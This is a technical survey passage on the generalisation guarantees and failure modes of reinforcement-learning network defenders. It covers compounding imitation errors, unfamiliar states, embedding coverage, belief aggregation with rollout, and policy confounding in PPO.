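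Testing single changes works better for finding jumps than for finding merged states. If no single change moves the embedding by more than $C$, then ten changes move it by at most $10C$, provided that the test also covered the states in between. But two changes that each move the embedding can cancel out, so the test can miss merged states. In the two-bit example, changing one host from 01 to 00 alters the sum, and so does changing the other from 10 to 11, but making both changes leaves it the same. To catch such cases, a tester can search the saved embeddings for close neighbours whose network states differ in several places, and run step 5 on those pairs as well.

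## Tracing how actions lead outside the training states and which guarantees lapse

A network defender's actions partly determine its next input, whereas an image classifier's predictions have no influence on the next image it receives. If the defender restores a host, the next state contains a clean host, and if it sleeps, the attacker may have advanced. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this influence breaks the standard supervised learning assumption that training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. One wrong action can lead to a state the policy was not trained on, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

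The attacker also influences the next state. Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *CyberWorld*, separate the attacker's habits from the workings of the network. Slightly simplified, their formula is

$$P_c(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b P_{\mathrm{mech}}(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\pi_c(b).$$

Here $b$ is the attacker's action, $\pi_c(b)$ is the probability that an attacker with strategy $c$ chooses it, and $P_{\mathrm{mech}}$ describes the mechanics of the network, such as which exploits work against which services. Suppose an exploit against an enterprise server succeeds half the time. An attacker that tries it in 90% of steps takes the server with probability 0.45 per step, and one that tries it in 20% of steps takes it with probability 0.1. The defender therefore faces a different transition function $P$ for each attacker, even though the mechanics are the same. Including users' actions would add another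 sum of the same form.

CyberWorld is a defender with a learned world model, which predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. Masukawa and colleagues argue that such a model can in principle keep what it has learned about the mechanics when the attacker changes. But the only action it receives as input is the defender's, so its predictions also reflect the habits of the attackers it trained against.

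### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell studied policies that copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their main theorem. An episode has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the copy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then

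$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square comes from multiplying two factors of $T$. The copy has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may be in states that the expert never visits for up to $T$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ doesn't limit its errors. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Doubling the episode length raises this to 40. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100. The bound is tight, in that Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem where the extra cost grows with the square of $T$.

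The theorem assumes that we know the error rate only on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues also prove a version for an $\varepsilon$ measured on the states that the copy itself visits:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

The new quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. To prove the bound, we start with the copy choosing every action in the episode, then hand the steps to the expert one at a time, beginning with the last. Each handover changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step, and there are $T$ handovers. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. If some mistakes cannot be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of $T$.

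Later work has narrowed the cases in which errors compound. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls quadratic growth a worst case. If the copy's neural network can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data reduces $\varepsilon$ to zero, leaving no error to compound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove linear growth for copying a deterministic expert if the copy uses the same policy at every step and trains on the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action). They show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for experts that randomise. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) demonstrates exponential growth even in stable systems, but that result doesn't cover a defender that picks from 145 separate actions.

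For discounted rewards, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives the corresponding bound on the loss in value:

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $\varepsilon$ is now the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the copy's action probabilities differ from the expert's. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ it comes to about 2,800 $R_{\max}$. Where all rewards are negative or zero, as in CAGE Challenge 2, two policies can't differ by more than 100 $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.0000125.

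A defender trained with PPO learns from states that its own actions produced, so it has already experienced the consequences of many of its own mistakes. As long as the live network behaves like the simulator, the defender is closer to the $uT\varepsilon$ case. If the attacker, the users or the topology change, it faces states it did not train on, much like a cloned policy that has strayed from the expert's states. A separately trained encoder can also have gaps in its training data. Ramamurthy and Dhir pre-train the encoder of their third variant on ten 50-step episodes per topology but evaluate the defender over 100 steps, so the encoder's training data may lack situations that develop only late in an episode.

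### Leaving and returning

Suppose that a defender starts an episode of 100 steps in known states and has a 1% chance per step of leaving them. The probability of leaving at least once is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If it can never return, the expected number of steps outside is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37.$$

If the defender now has a 50% chance of returning on each step it spends outside, the probability $p_t$ of being outside after step $t$ follows $p_{t+1}=0.5\,p_t+0.01\,(1-p_t)$. This probability soon settles at $0.01/0.51$, just under 2%, or about 2 steps in 100. The chance of leaving at least once is still 63%, so a test that only recorded whether an episode ever left the known states couldn't distinguish these two defenders.

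Suppose each step earns a reward of −0.2 inside the known states and −3 outside. These values are illustrative, but Ramamurthy and Dhir report totals of about −13 to −20 over 100 steps for several defenders on the networks they were trained on, and nearly −3 per step for a defender without a graph encoder after the topology changed.

| Chance of leaving, per step | Chance of returning, per step | Expected steps outside | Extra cost |
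|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37 | 104 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 22 | 60 |
| 1% | 10% | 8 | 23 |
| 1% | 50% | 2 | 5 |

Halving the chance of leaving saves 44 points. A 10% chance of returning saves 81, although the defender still leaves as often as before. Anyone testing a defender should therefore measure how long it stays outside as well as how often it leaves. (Safety filters and invariant sets, which restrict the defender's actions so that the network stays within known states, work on the chance of leaving.)

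The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the probabilities are constant. An attacker who discovers that the defender performs badly in an unusual state will steer the network there, which raises the chance of leaving the training states. The attacker may also use the time outside them to make return harder, for instance by taking more hosts. Return also depends partly on the defender's actions in states it wasn't trained on, and training doesn't always include practice at recovering. If an action makes the simulation fail, Ramamurthy and Dhir subtract 1,500 points and end the episode, which teaches the policy to avoid such actions but not how to recover from them.

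### Familiar states and familiar embeddings

So far, "outside" has meant an unfamiliar network state. But the policy takes the embedding as input, and an unfamiliar state can have a familiar embedding. The state and the embedding can each be familiar or unfamiliar, which gives four combinations.

| | Embedding near training embeddings | Embedding far from training embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| **State occurred in training** | Normal operation | Impossible with a fixed encoder; suggests that someone changed the encoder or the input format |
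| **State never occurred in training** | Useful generalisation, or a silent failure | Visible departure; the policy's action is untested but may be right |

The bottom left cell includes most of the benefit of using an encoder. For example, when the idle fourteenth machine joins, the policy can correctly act as it did before. But if the new state requires a different action, the defender fails without any internal sign, because its action probabilities and value estimate depend only on the embedding and look the same as in normal operation.

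In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) made every decoy in CAGE Challenge 2 stop working after step 20, as if the attacker had learned to recognise them. The simulator's four bits per host don't show whether a decoy still fools the attacker. A PPO defender from Cardiff University, one of the best on the challenge, had an average cost of 13.7 over 100 steps when the decoys worked and 57.5 when they failed. Part of that increase was unavoidable, since the best method tested, which could adapt, still averaged 37.9. One can treat the attacker's knowledge as part of the state or as a change in $P$, but either way the defender sees nothing new until the attack has progressed.

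In that experiment the observation lacks the information, so no encoder could help, and the builder would need another sensor or a test of the decoys. A better encoder would help with the two ring networks from the previous section, because the graph contains the difference but message passing loses it. A builder who finds a silent failure should therefore compare the raw observations before changing the encoder.

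### What training data cannot settle

No training method can guarantee good actions everywhere from training data alone. The proof uses two networks, A and B, with the same rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action that came up in training. With the same random numbers, training therefore generates the same data and produces the same policy in both.

Now both networks enter a state that training never included. The attacker has a new exploit that works against Enterprise1 in network A and against Enterprise2 in network B. The defender has time to set up a decoy on only one server, and it loses 10 points if it chooses the wrong one, because the attacker then disrupts the operational server. If the policy protects Enterprise1 with probability $q$, its expected loss is $10(1-q)$ in A and $10q$ in B. The two losses add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. A policy that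 doesn't randomise loses the full 10 in one of the networks.

More episodes in the same simulator wouldn't help, because they would also be the same for A and B. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make a similar point about policies that copy an expert. If the expert's states in training and in use don't overlap, even infinite training data cannot determine what the expert would do. They therefore let the policy stop, and they count costs only until it does, but an attack on a network continues after the defender stops.

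The argument rules out a guarantee, but the defender may still do well, because real networks aren't built to contradict the defender's training data. A guarantee would require either an assumption that connects unseen states to seen ones or information from the new network. A graph encoder with shared weights relies on such an assumption, that hosts with similar features and connections need similar treatment. This is often right, but the training data can't confirm it for states outside the data.

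When the encoder merges states that need opposite actions, the same result occurs inside a single network. In this case, extra data doesn't help, even if it includes both states, unless the encoder also changes.

### Average return on the training distribution

The most common evidence for a defender is its average return in the simulator. If $n$ independent episodes have mean return $m$ and standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

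$$m\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Ramamurthy and Dhir report a mean score of −15.00, with a standard deviation of 3.67, over 1,000 episodes for their third variant on a ten-host network. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about −15.2 to −14.8. The interval holds for new episodes on the same network with the same mixture of attackers and the same users, if any.

The estimate is no longer justified once that mixture changes. Suppose 5% of live episodes run in unfamiliar states, with a penalty of 3 per step, or 300 in total. The average return drops from −15 to 0.95 × (−15) + 0.05 × (−300), or about −29, which nearly doubles the average penalty. If nobody knows the share of unfamiliar episodes or their penalty, no interval computed from simulator episodes can bound the average penalty in live episodes.

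An average can also hide rare disasters within the training distribution. A defender that loses 5 points in each of 99 episodes and 1,005 in the hundredth also averages −15. Anyone judging a defender should look at the scores from its worst episodes as well as the mean.

Training in a state gives a defender a chance to learn how to act there, but doesn't guarantee that it will do well. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained their first variant on different numbers of topologies, and its average return was −31 with eight topologies and −876 with 1,024. Each defender had trained on the topologies in its set, although with 1,024 topologies, some 20,000 training episodes amounted to only about 20 per topology. In Hammar and colleagues' comparison on the standard version of CAGE Challenge 2, an ordinary PPO defender that acted on the latest observation had an average cost of 280 after 1,000 minutes of training,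 against 13.7 for the Cardiff defender.

### Value bounds for learned embeddings

A stronger kind of guarantee connects the quality of the embedding to the value of states. Its best-known form is the DeepMDP bound, which Carles Gelada and colleagues published in 2019. It requires a world model that predicts the reward and the next embedding. $L_R$ is the average error of the predicted reward. $L_P$ is the average optimal transport distance between the predicted and the actual distribution of next embeddings. If $V$ is the true value of a policy that acts on the embedding, and $\bar V$ the value that the world model assigns to it, then

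$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|V(s)-\bar V(E(s))\big|\;\le\;\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\bar V$, and all averages are over the states and actions that come up in the long run under the policy.

The value error at one state is at most the reward error, plus $\gamma K$ times the error in the next embedding, plus $\gamma$ times the value error at the next state. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the average value error appears on both sides of the inequality. Solving for it divides the other terms by $1-\gamma$.

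*Deep SPI* (2025) gives the constant as

$$K=\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P},$$

where $K_R$ and $K_P$ are the Lipschitz constants of the predicted reward and the predicted transitions under the policy. Take $\gamma=0.9$, $K_R=K_P=1$, a reward error of 0.05 and a transition error of 0.02. Then $K=10$ and the bound is (0.05 + 0.18)/0.1 = 2.3. A defender that loses 0.2 per step has a value of −2, so the permitted error exceeds the value itself. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound rises to 203, against a value of −20. And if the predicted transitions stretch distances by 1.2 at $\gamma=0.9$, then $\gamma K_P$ exceeds 1 and the formula gives no finite constant.

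The more serious limitation is that the errors are averages over visited states. A state that accounts for one visit in 10,000 can have a value error of 1,000 and add only 0.1 to the average. A state that never occurs adds nothing, however wrong the model is there. *Deep SPI* extends the bound to a policy other than the one that collected the data, with an extra term for how far the two policies differ. This covers a change in the defender's behaviour, but a new attacker changes $P$, so the errors measured under the old $P$ no longer apply.

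Related bounds make their assumption about the embedding more explicit. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) assumes that the distance between two embeddings matches the bisimulation distance between the two states up to a fixed error. This assumption is false in a silent failure, where the embeddings are close but the states behave differently. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to several tasks, using a second encoder that summarises recent transitions to identify the current task. If each attack strategy counts as a task, such a bound also depends on how well that summary identifies the attacker's strategy.

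None of Ramamurthy and Dhir's loss functions trains a model to predict rewards or next embeddings, so there is no $L_R$ or $L_P$ for their defenders to put into the formula. This kind of bound requires training a world model alongside the policy and measuring the model's errors on fresh episodes.

### Coverage of the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past decisions, without trying out new ones. Its guarantees usually require the log to cover the states and actions that matter. A standard measure of coverage is

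$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of a state and action in the log and $d(s,a)$ their share when the policy is in use. An average error of $e$ on the log then becomes at most $C\,e$ in use, because no state and action gain more than a factor $C$ in weight. If one combination makes up 0.1% of the log and 5% of live operation, $C$ is at least 50, and an average error of 0.1 could grow to 5. If the combination is missing from the log, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is gone.

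Older theorems require coverage for every policy that the learner might consider. Methods that assume the worst about poorly covered actions need coverage only for the policy they are compared against. Both requirements apply to actions as well as states, so if the log contains a compromised server but nobody restored it, the log has no coverage for Restore in that state.

Demonstrations cannot practically cover every state of a network. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the performance gap between a deterministic expert and a policy that copies it, without assuming any similarity between states. The bound is on the order of $|S|H^2/N$, for $|S|$ states, episodes of $H$ steps and $N$ demonstrations. With Le and Stadler's $10^{39}$ states and 100 steps, it would take about $10^{43}$ demonstrations to reduce the bound to 1. Partial coverage can still help a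 lot. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* reports preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage prevent errors from compounding, even in unstable systems.

Measuring coverage on embeddings can hide states missing from the log, though it is easier because there are fewer distinct embeddings than states. Suppose two states share an embedding. One made up 10% of the log and the other never appeared, but in live operation each makes up 5%. The embedding's share is 10% in both the log and live operation, so the ratio of live to logged share is 1, while the ratio for the missing state is infinite. Relying on coverage also requires logged outcomes to remain valid. If a new attacker breaks through a defence that used to hold, the outcomes in the log are wrong even though it covers the right states and actions.

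### Certified robustness

A robustness certificate is a proof that the chosen action stays the same for every input within some distance of the current one. The previous section calculated such a distance for embeddings. To express it as a change to the network, let the chosen action lead by $m$, let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the difference in scores, and let $C_E$ be the upper Lipschitz constant of the encoder. The action can't change within the radius

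$$r=\frac{m}{K\,C_E}.$$

This example uses the earlier figures, with Sleep ahead by 0.4 and $K=100$, and measures network distance in newly compromised hosts. With mean pooling and no messages between neighbours, $C_E$ is 1/13 on the factory network, so the radius is 0.05 hosts. The smallest possible change is one host, so the certificate covers no possible change. On a network of 1,000 hosts, $C_E$ is 1/1,000 and the radius is 4. The certificate then guarantees that the defender will keep choosing Sleep while the attacker compromises three more hosts.

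Certificates were developed mainly for classifiers, where a slightly altered picture of a cat should still count as a cat. In a network, a small change may be harmless noise, such as one false alert, or it may be the one compromise that requires action. A certificate that the policy's action will stay the same is valuable in the first case and harmful in the second, when the operator needs the policy to respond, and the mathematics is the same for both.

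Large changes, such as isolating a subnet, will usually lie beyond the radius, where the certificate does not apply. A certificate based only on embedding distance is also flawed because merged states are at distance 0 from each other, so it automatically covers all of them, including those that need a different action.

### Belief aggregation: a proved bound and its conditions

Hammar and colleagues obtain a guarantee differently, by starting from an explicit model of the network and simplifying it in a way that introduces a known error. Their defender acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the network given everything observed so far.

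1. A particle filter estimates the belief. It keeps a set of sample states, moves them forward according to the model, and favours those that best explain the latest alerts.
2. The method groups states into feature states. In the running example, which has several copies of a service in different network zones, a feature state records for each zone whether the attacker has compromised any copy there.
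3. It rounds every belief to the nearest one on a grid. With a resolution of 2, each probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Eight copies, each compromised or not, have 256 possible states, which gives 32,896 grid beliefs if every state keeps its own feature state.
4. Dynamic programming, which works out the best action for every grid belief by repeatedly updating costs, produces a base policy.

Let $J^*(b)$ be the lowest achievable cost from belief $b$, $\tilde J(b)$ the approximation and $\alpha$ the discount factor. Then, for every belief,

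$$|\tilde J(b)-J^*(b)|\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in $J^*$ between two beliefs that the method rounds to the same grid point. If the optimal costs of such beliefs differ by at most 0.5 and $\alpha=0.95$, the approximation is off by at most 10.

Rounding merges beliefs just as an encoder merges states, and $\epsilon$ measures how much that merging matters. Unlike with a learned embedding, the bound holds for every belief over the model's states, including beliefs that never came up in simulation. But it requires an explicit model of what happens in all those states. The guarantee doesn't cover a host or an exploit that the model omits, so the gaps are now states missing from the model rather than from training.

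The bound is also hard to evaluate, since $\epsilon$ depends on the unknown $J^*$. For a single copy of the service, Hammar and colleagues could compute $J^*$ exactly, and there the bound was loose but improved with a finer grid. For CAGE Challenge 2, they had to use 427,500 feature states and a resolution of 1. Every grid belief then puts all its probability on one feature state, so a belief split 60% to 40% between two states is rounded to 100% on one. They also tried replacing the hand-made features with learned ones, which they obtained by clustering the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer into four groups. The learned features did about as well as the zones on small systems, but led to clearly higher costs as the number of copies grew.

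During live operation the method adds rollout. Before each action it simulates several steps ahead with the current model, follows the base policy from there, and picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. The average costs on CAGE Challenge 2 with the B-line attacker show how much this contributes. (The tree search is the method that Hammar, Dhir and Stadler designed for this challenge.)

| Defender | Decoys work throughout | Decoys fail after step 20 |
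|---|---|---|
| Cardiff PPO | 13.7 | 57.5 |
| Base policy from belief aggregation | 15.2 | 61.7 |
| Base policy with rollout | 13.2 | 37.9 |
| Tree search, 30 seconds per action | 13.3 | 38.7 |

Without rollout, the change hurt the base policy as much as it hurt the PPO defender. The base policy's error bound applied to a model in which decoys work, so it gave no guarantee once they stopped working. Rollout helped because it can use an updated model without repeating the offline computation.

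On a physical testbed with eight copies of a service, new background processes changed the pattern of alerts after step 200. The PPO defender's cost was 19.7 without the change and 49.7 with it, while the cost with rollout was 20.1 without the change and 20.9 with it. Rollout adapted in 19 seconds, within the 30-second time step, and PPO needed more than 30 minutes of retraining on the same hardware.

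Rollout also guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the base policy if the estimate $\tilde J_\mu$ of the base policy's cost is exact. In practice the estimate is only approximate because it comes from a limited number of simulations. With $\ell$ steps of lookahead, the new policy's cost differs from the optimum by at most $2\alpha^{\ell}/(1-\alpha)$ times the error $\lVert\tilde J_\mu-J^*\rVert$, which is a factor of 36 for two steps at $\alpha=0.95$. The measured results are far better than this bound.

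All of this relies on somebody noticing the change and updating the model, which is easy when a link is added and harder when an attacker has learned to recognise decoys. Hammar and colleagues also assume that the attacker follows a fixed strategy, so neither bound covers an attacker who adapts to the defender.

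## Testing outside the training states: results from reinforcement learning in general

When a policy fails in an unfamiliar state, the encoder may have lost information the policy needed, or the policy may have failed to use information that was still in the embedding. Retraining the policy can fix only the second problem, because it can't restore information that the encoder drops. Outside network defence, researchers have mostly studied these problems in simulated robots and small grid worlds, where they can control what the encoder and the policy are each trained on.

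### New to the policy, or new to the encoder as well

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies for a robot finger with three joints. The finger has to touch a cube in a bowl-shaped arena or push it to a target. Each encoder is a variational autoencoder, which compresses a camera image into ten numbers and learns by reconstructing the image from them. After training each encoder, the researchers froze it and trained policies on its output and the finger's joint angles and velocities. Ramamurthy and Dhir's third variant also trains the encoder before the policy.

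The encoders were trained on images with eight cube colours and the policies on only four of those, so a policy could be tested on a colour that had appeared only in the encoder's training.

| Test | New to the policy? | New to the encoder? | Does the reward in training predict the reward in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the other four colours | Yes | No | Yes |
| A colour outside the eight | Yes | Yes | No |

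Similarly, the standard measures of an encoder's quality, such as its reconstruction error, reliably predicted how well policies would do only when the encoder had been trained on the colour.

A different measure did predict how well policies would cope with new colours. The researchers trained small neural networks (probes) to predict the joint angles and the cube's position from the embedding, then tested the probes on images with a different set of colours. Encoders whose probes stayed accurate under a shift tended to produce policies that still performed well under a similar shift. Most of this correlation came from the probes for the cube's position and rotation, which the policy needs and can't get from the joint sensors. Probing also takes about a thousandth of the compute needed to train a policy to reach the cube.

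Someone building a network defender could train a probe on embeddings from some topologies to predict how many hosts in each subnet the attacker controls, then test it on other topologies. If the probe is still accurate where the policy chooses badly, the embedding contains the information and the problem is more likely in the policy. If the probe fails, the encoder has either lost the information or encoded it in a way that neither the probe nor the policy can use. But the correlation only ranks encoders, so it doesn't give a score above which an encoder is safe.

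Many of the policies generalised surprisingly well. When a sphere replaced the cube, in a colour that was also new to the encoder, almost 70% of the policies still brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers also picked 50 policies whose encoders had good probe scores on real photographs and ran them on the physical robot with a green and a blue cube. About 80% came within 5 cm, without any training on the real machine. (These 50 were a selection of promising candidates, so the figure says little about an average policy.)

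Training the encoder on images with added noise improved results on shifts it had not seen. Disentanglement, where each coordinate of the embedding tracks one property of the scene, made no difference between encoders that held the same amount of information.

These results cover only autoencoders and one kind of robot, and Träuble and colleagues warn against transferring them directly to other applications. Their relevance to network defence is also limited because a cube's colour has no effect on what the finger should do. The tests therefore measure whether a policy carries on as before, and can't show whether it would notice a change that requires a different action. The robot's actions also can't change the colour. Later work instead studied states that the agent reaches through its own movements.

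### Habits that the representation absorbs

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent can learn to ignore information that it will later need, because its own policy is regular. The paper calls this policy confounding. In the main example, an agent in a maze receives a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 1, and each step loses 0.1. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to, because its location shows which signal it received.

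Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. An agent that relies on its location alone then heads for the wrong goal. Average returns dropped, although the states after the slip can also occur in the original maze. The researchers call this a failure to generalise out of trajectory, because only the route to those states has changed.

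Their definition compares two quantities. For a representation $\Phi$ and a policy $\pi$, confounding occurs if for some state and action

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next representation. The left side is the reward among the states that the policy actually visits and that share this representation. The right side covers all states that share it, whether the policy visits them or not. For an agent that has reached the green goal, the left side is +1, because under its habits only a green signal leads there. The right side is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

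A network defender could acquire a similar habit. Suppose it always sets up a decoy on Enterprise1 in its first step. The decoy is then present in every later training state, so the policy can ignore the features that show it without losing reward. If an administrator reinstalls the server and wipes the decoy, a policy that ignores those features continues as if the decoy were still there, even though the graph shows that it has gone. An encoder that learns from the reward together with the policy may drop the decoy from the embedding. An encoder that was trained to reconstruct graphs and then frozen is more likely to keep it. If it does, only the policy needs retraining.

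Confounding can occur even when no information is hidden from the agent. In another of the test environments, the agent's observation is eight bits, seven for its column and one for its row. Its usual route never enters the bottom row, so the agent can ignore the row bit. A diversion sign then forces the agent into the bottom row, where that bit matters.

In all three environments, PPO's return in the altered version rose at first and then fell as the policy settled on one route. A builder who compares saved versions of a defender only by their training return may pick one that performs worse on detours. DQN, which learns from a stored collection of past experience, still performed optimally in both versions long after it had converged. In the icy maze, DQN stayed robust when it stored the last 100,000 experiences but lost performance when it stored only the last 10,000, because recent experience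 came from nearly identical policies.

Random actions also helped. DQN with the small collection recovered when it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. PPO stopped degrading in the icy maze when random actions replaced 20% of its own. Random actions were not always enough in an environment where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door, because they rarely produce a long, specific detour. Suau and colleagues built these environments to expose the problem, and leave open how often it occurs in realistic tasks. The finding still deserves attention in network defence, where most defenders train with PPO against a few scripted attackers.

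### How the advantage function counteracts habits

PPO normally learns from the advantage of each action, which is the action's value $Q(s,a)$ (the expected sum of rewards after taking it) minus the average value $V$ of the state. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows that this subtraction counteracts confounding.

Suppose the representation merges several states. Let $p$ be the probability of one particular combination of state and action among all those that share the representation, and $\tilde Q$ the average value of the others. Then $V = pQ + (1-p)\tilde Q$, and subtracting gives

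$$A = Q - V = (1-p)\,(Q-\tilde Q).$$

The more common a combination is, the smaller its advantage, so rare combinations count for more in each update.

For example, in the environment with the key, the agent stands next to the door, at location 6, and may or may not have fetched the key. Opening the door earns 1 point with the key and 0 without it. The representation contains only the location.

| Policy | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage without the key |
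|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| Chooses the best action 90% of the time | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The values $Q$ stay at 1 with the key and 0 without it under both policies. Training on $Q$ therefore strongly reinforces opening the door when the agent has the key, but doesn't discourage it when the agent lacks the key. Since the agent nearly always has the key at that point, it learns to open the door whatever it is carrying. Advantages have opposite signs in the two cases, so training on them encourages the network to keep distinguishing them.

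In experiments with ten random seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the original and altered versions of all three environments, while agents trained on $Q$ did poorly in the altered ones. Suau also compared each policy's action probabilities with and without the key. Agents trained on $Q$ came to ignore the key in places, while those trained on advantages kept responding to it. The same comparison would work for a network defender, with a decoy or a compromise bit in place of the key.

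PPO also used advantages in the earlier study, yet it failed there. Suau suspects that normalisation was the cause. Most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch of training data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, in a batch from the 90% policy where the agent always has the key, moving to the door has an advantage of 0.006 and moving away has an advantage of −0.044, so the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015. Normalising turns the 0.006 into 0.33, so training reinforces the habit about 55 times more strongly. In the experiment with the key, switching normalisation on was enough to make the agents fail in the altered version.

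The setting is easy to change and worth testing in any PPO defender, but the effect has limits. A large advantage can't help if the rare combination never appears in a batch, and under the 90% policy the agent almost never stands at the door without the key. The theorem also assumes that the values come at least partly from observed returns, so it doesn't hold in this form if another network with the same representation estimates them instead. Suau used the same three small environments as before and says advantages don't guarantee a representation based on true causes.

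### How much detail to keep

The agents in the mazes failed because they discarded too much. Keeping everything has a cost too, since a very detailed representation makes almost every new situation look unfamiliar. Echchahed and Castro accordingly ask for a balance between information and simplicity. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study this balance for agents that sort their entire history of observations and actions into a finite number of abstract states. They prove a bound on the loss in a test whose starting states may be entirely different from those in training, and identify four sources of error:

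- The abstraction merges histories that need different actions.
- Training is too short for the agent to learn enough about every abstract state.
- The test leads to abstract states that training rarely or never reached.
- An abstract state behaves differently in the test than in training, so an action that was right in training is wrong in the test.

More abstract states reduce the error from merging but raise the number that training never reaches. Part of the bound makes this explicit. For $n$ abstract states and $T$ training steps, it contains the term

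$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1},$$

the expected share of test visits to abstract states that never occurred in training. With the two million steps that Ramamurthy and Dhir use, 20,000 abstract states would give a share of 1%, and two million would give 50%. The formula assumes that training and test frequencies are independent random draws. In ordinary operation they will usually resemble each other more than that, which makes the estimate pessimistic, but an attacker who seeks out unfamiliar states could make it optimistic.

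An experiment based on the children's game of hot and cold shows the trade-off. The agent moves on an infinite grid, doesn't know its position, and learns after each move only whether it got closer to the goal. Its abstract state is the sequence of its last few moves and their results. In training, the agent started within three steps of the goal, and in the main test it started 50 steps away. With a memory of one or two steps, it made many mistakes because it couldn't work out the direction of the goal. A memory of four steps worked best. With longer memories, mistakes increased again, and almost all the increase came from sequences that had never occurred in training. The agent rarely chose badly when it recognised a sequence.

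The experiment exaggerates the penalty for unfamiliar states. Mustakim and Lehnert listed the best actions for every sequence reachable from the training starts instead of training neural networks, and the agent acted at random when a sequence wasn't on the list. A neural network would treat an unfamiliar sequence like similar ones, which may work better than acting at random or, in a silent failure, worse.

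A second example needs just three abstract states. A sign at the start points left or right towards a goal, and the agent sees nothing more until it arrives. An agent that remembers only the sign can solve the task from any distance after training close to the goal. If it uses its full history instead, its performance soon falls to the level of random actions as the distance grows, because the longer histories are all new to it. Training still has to include both signs, because an agent that has only seen right arrows can't know what a left arrow means, whatever abstraction it uses.

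The bound weights the loss from merging states by how often a policy visits them, so if a policy always walks away from the reward, merging the entire task into one state counts as harmless. The habit in the icy maze looked harmless during training for the same reason. Mustakim and Lehnert's theorem avoids this problem by weighting errors by how often the policy visits each state during the test, but a builder can rarely know those visits in advance. The practical approach is to try several embedding sizes and test each on topologies or attackers left out of training.

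### Targets in latent space that no action can reach

Some systems choose a point in a latent space as the outcome they want and leave it to a decoder to find an action that produces it. This creates a problem even if the encoder represents every state well, because the chosen outcome may be impossible. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, investigate it for robots that learn from video. Their encoder $I$ takes a state $s$ and a later state $s'$ and turns the change between them into a vector, the latent action. A policy picks such a vector and the decoder translates it into a movement. For a target $z$ in state $s$, they define the realisation error as

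$$\delta(s,z)=\inf_{s'\in\mathcal R(s)}\lVert I(s,s')-z\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal R(s)$ is the set of states that the robot can reach from $s$. The error is 0 if some reachable change matches the target exactly.

In a simulated task with one cube, researchers took latent actions that were possible in one state and searched for movements that would produce them from other states. In 73% of these transfers, the smallest error they found exceeded their threshold. They also tested points on the line between pairs of latent actions that were both possible in the same state, and those errors exceeded the threshold too. Such a search can miss a solution, so these tests don't prove that the targets are out of reach.

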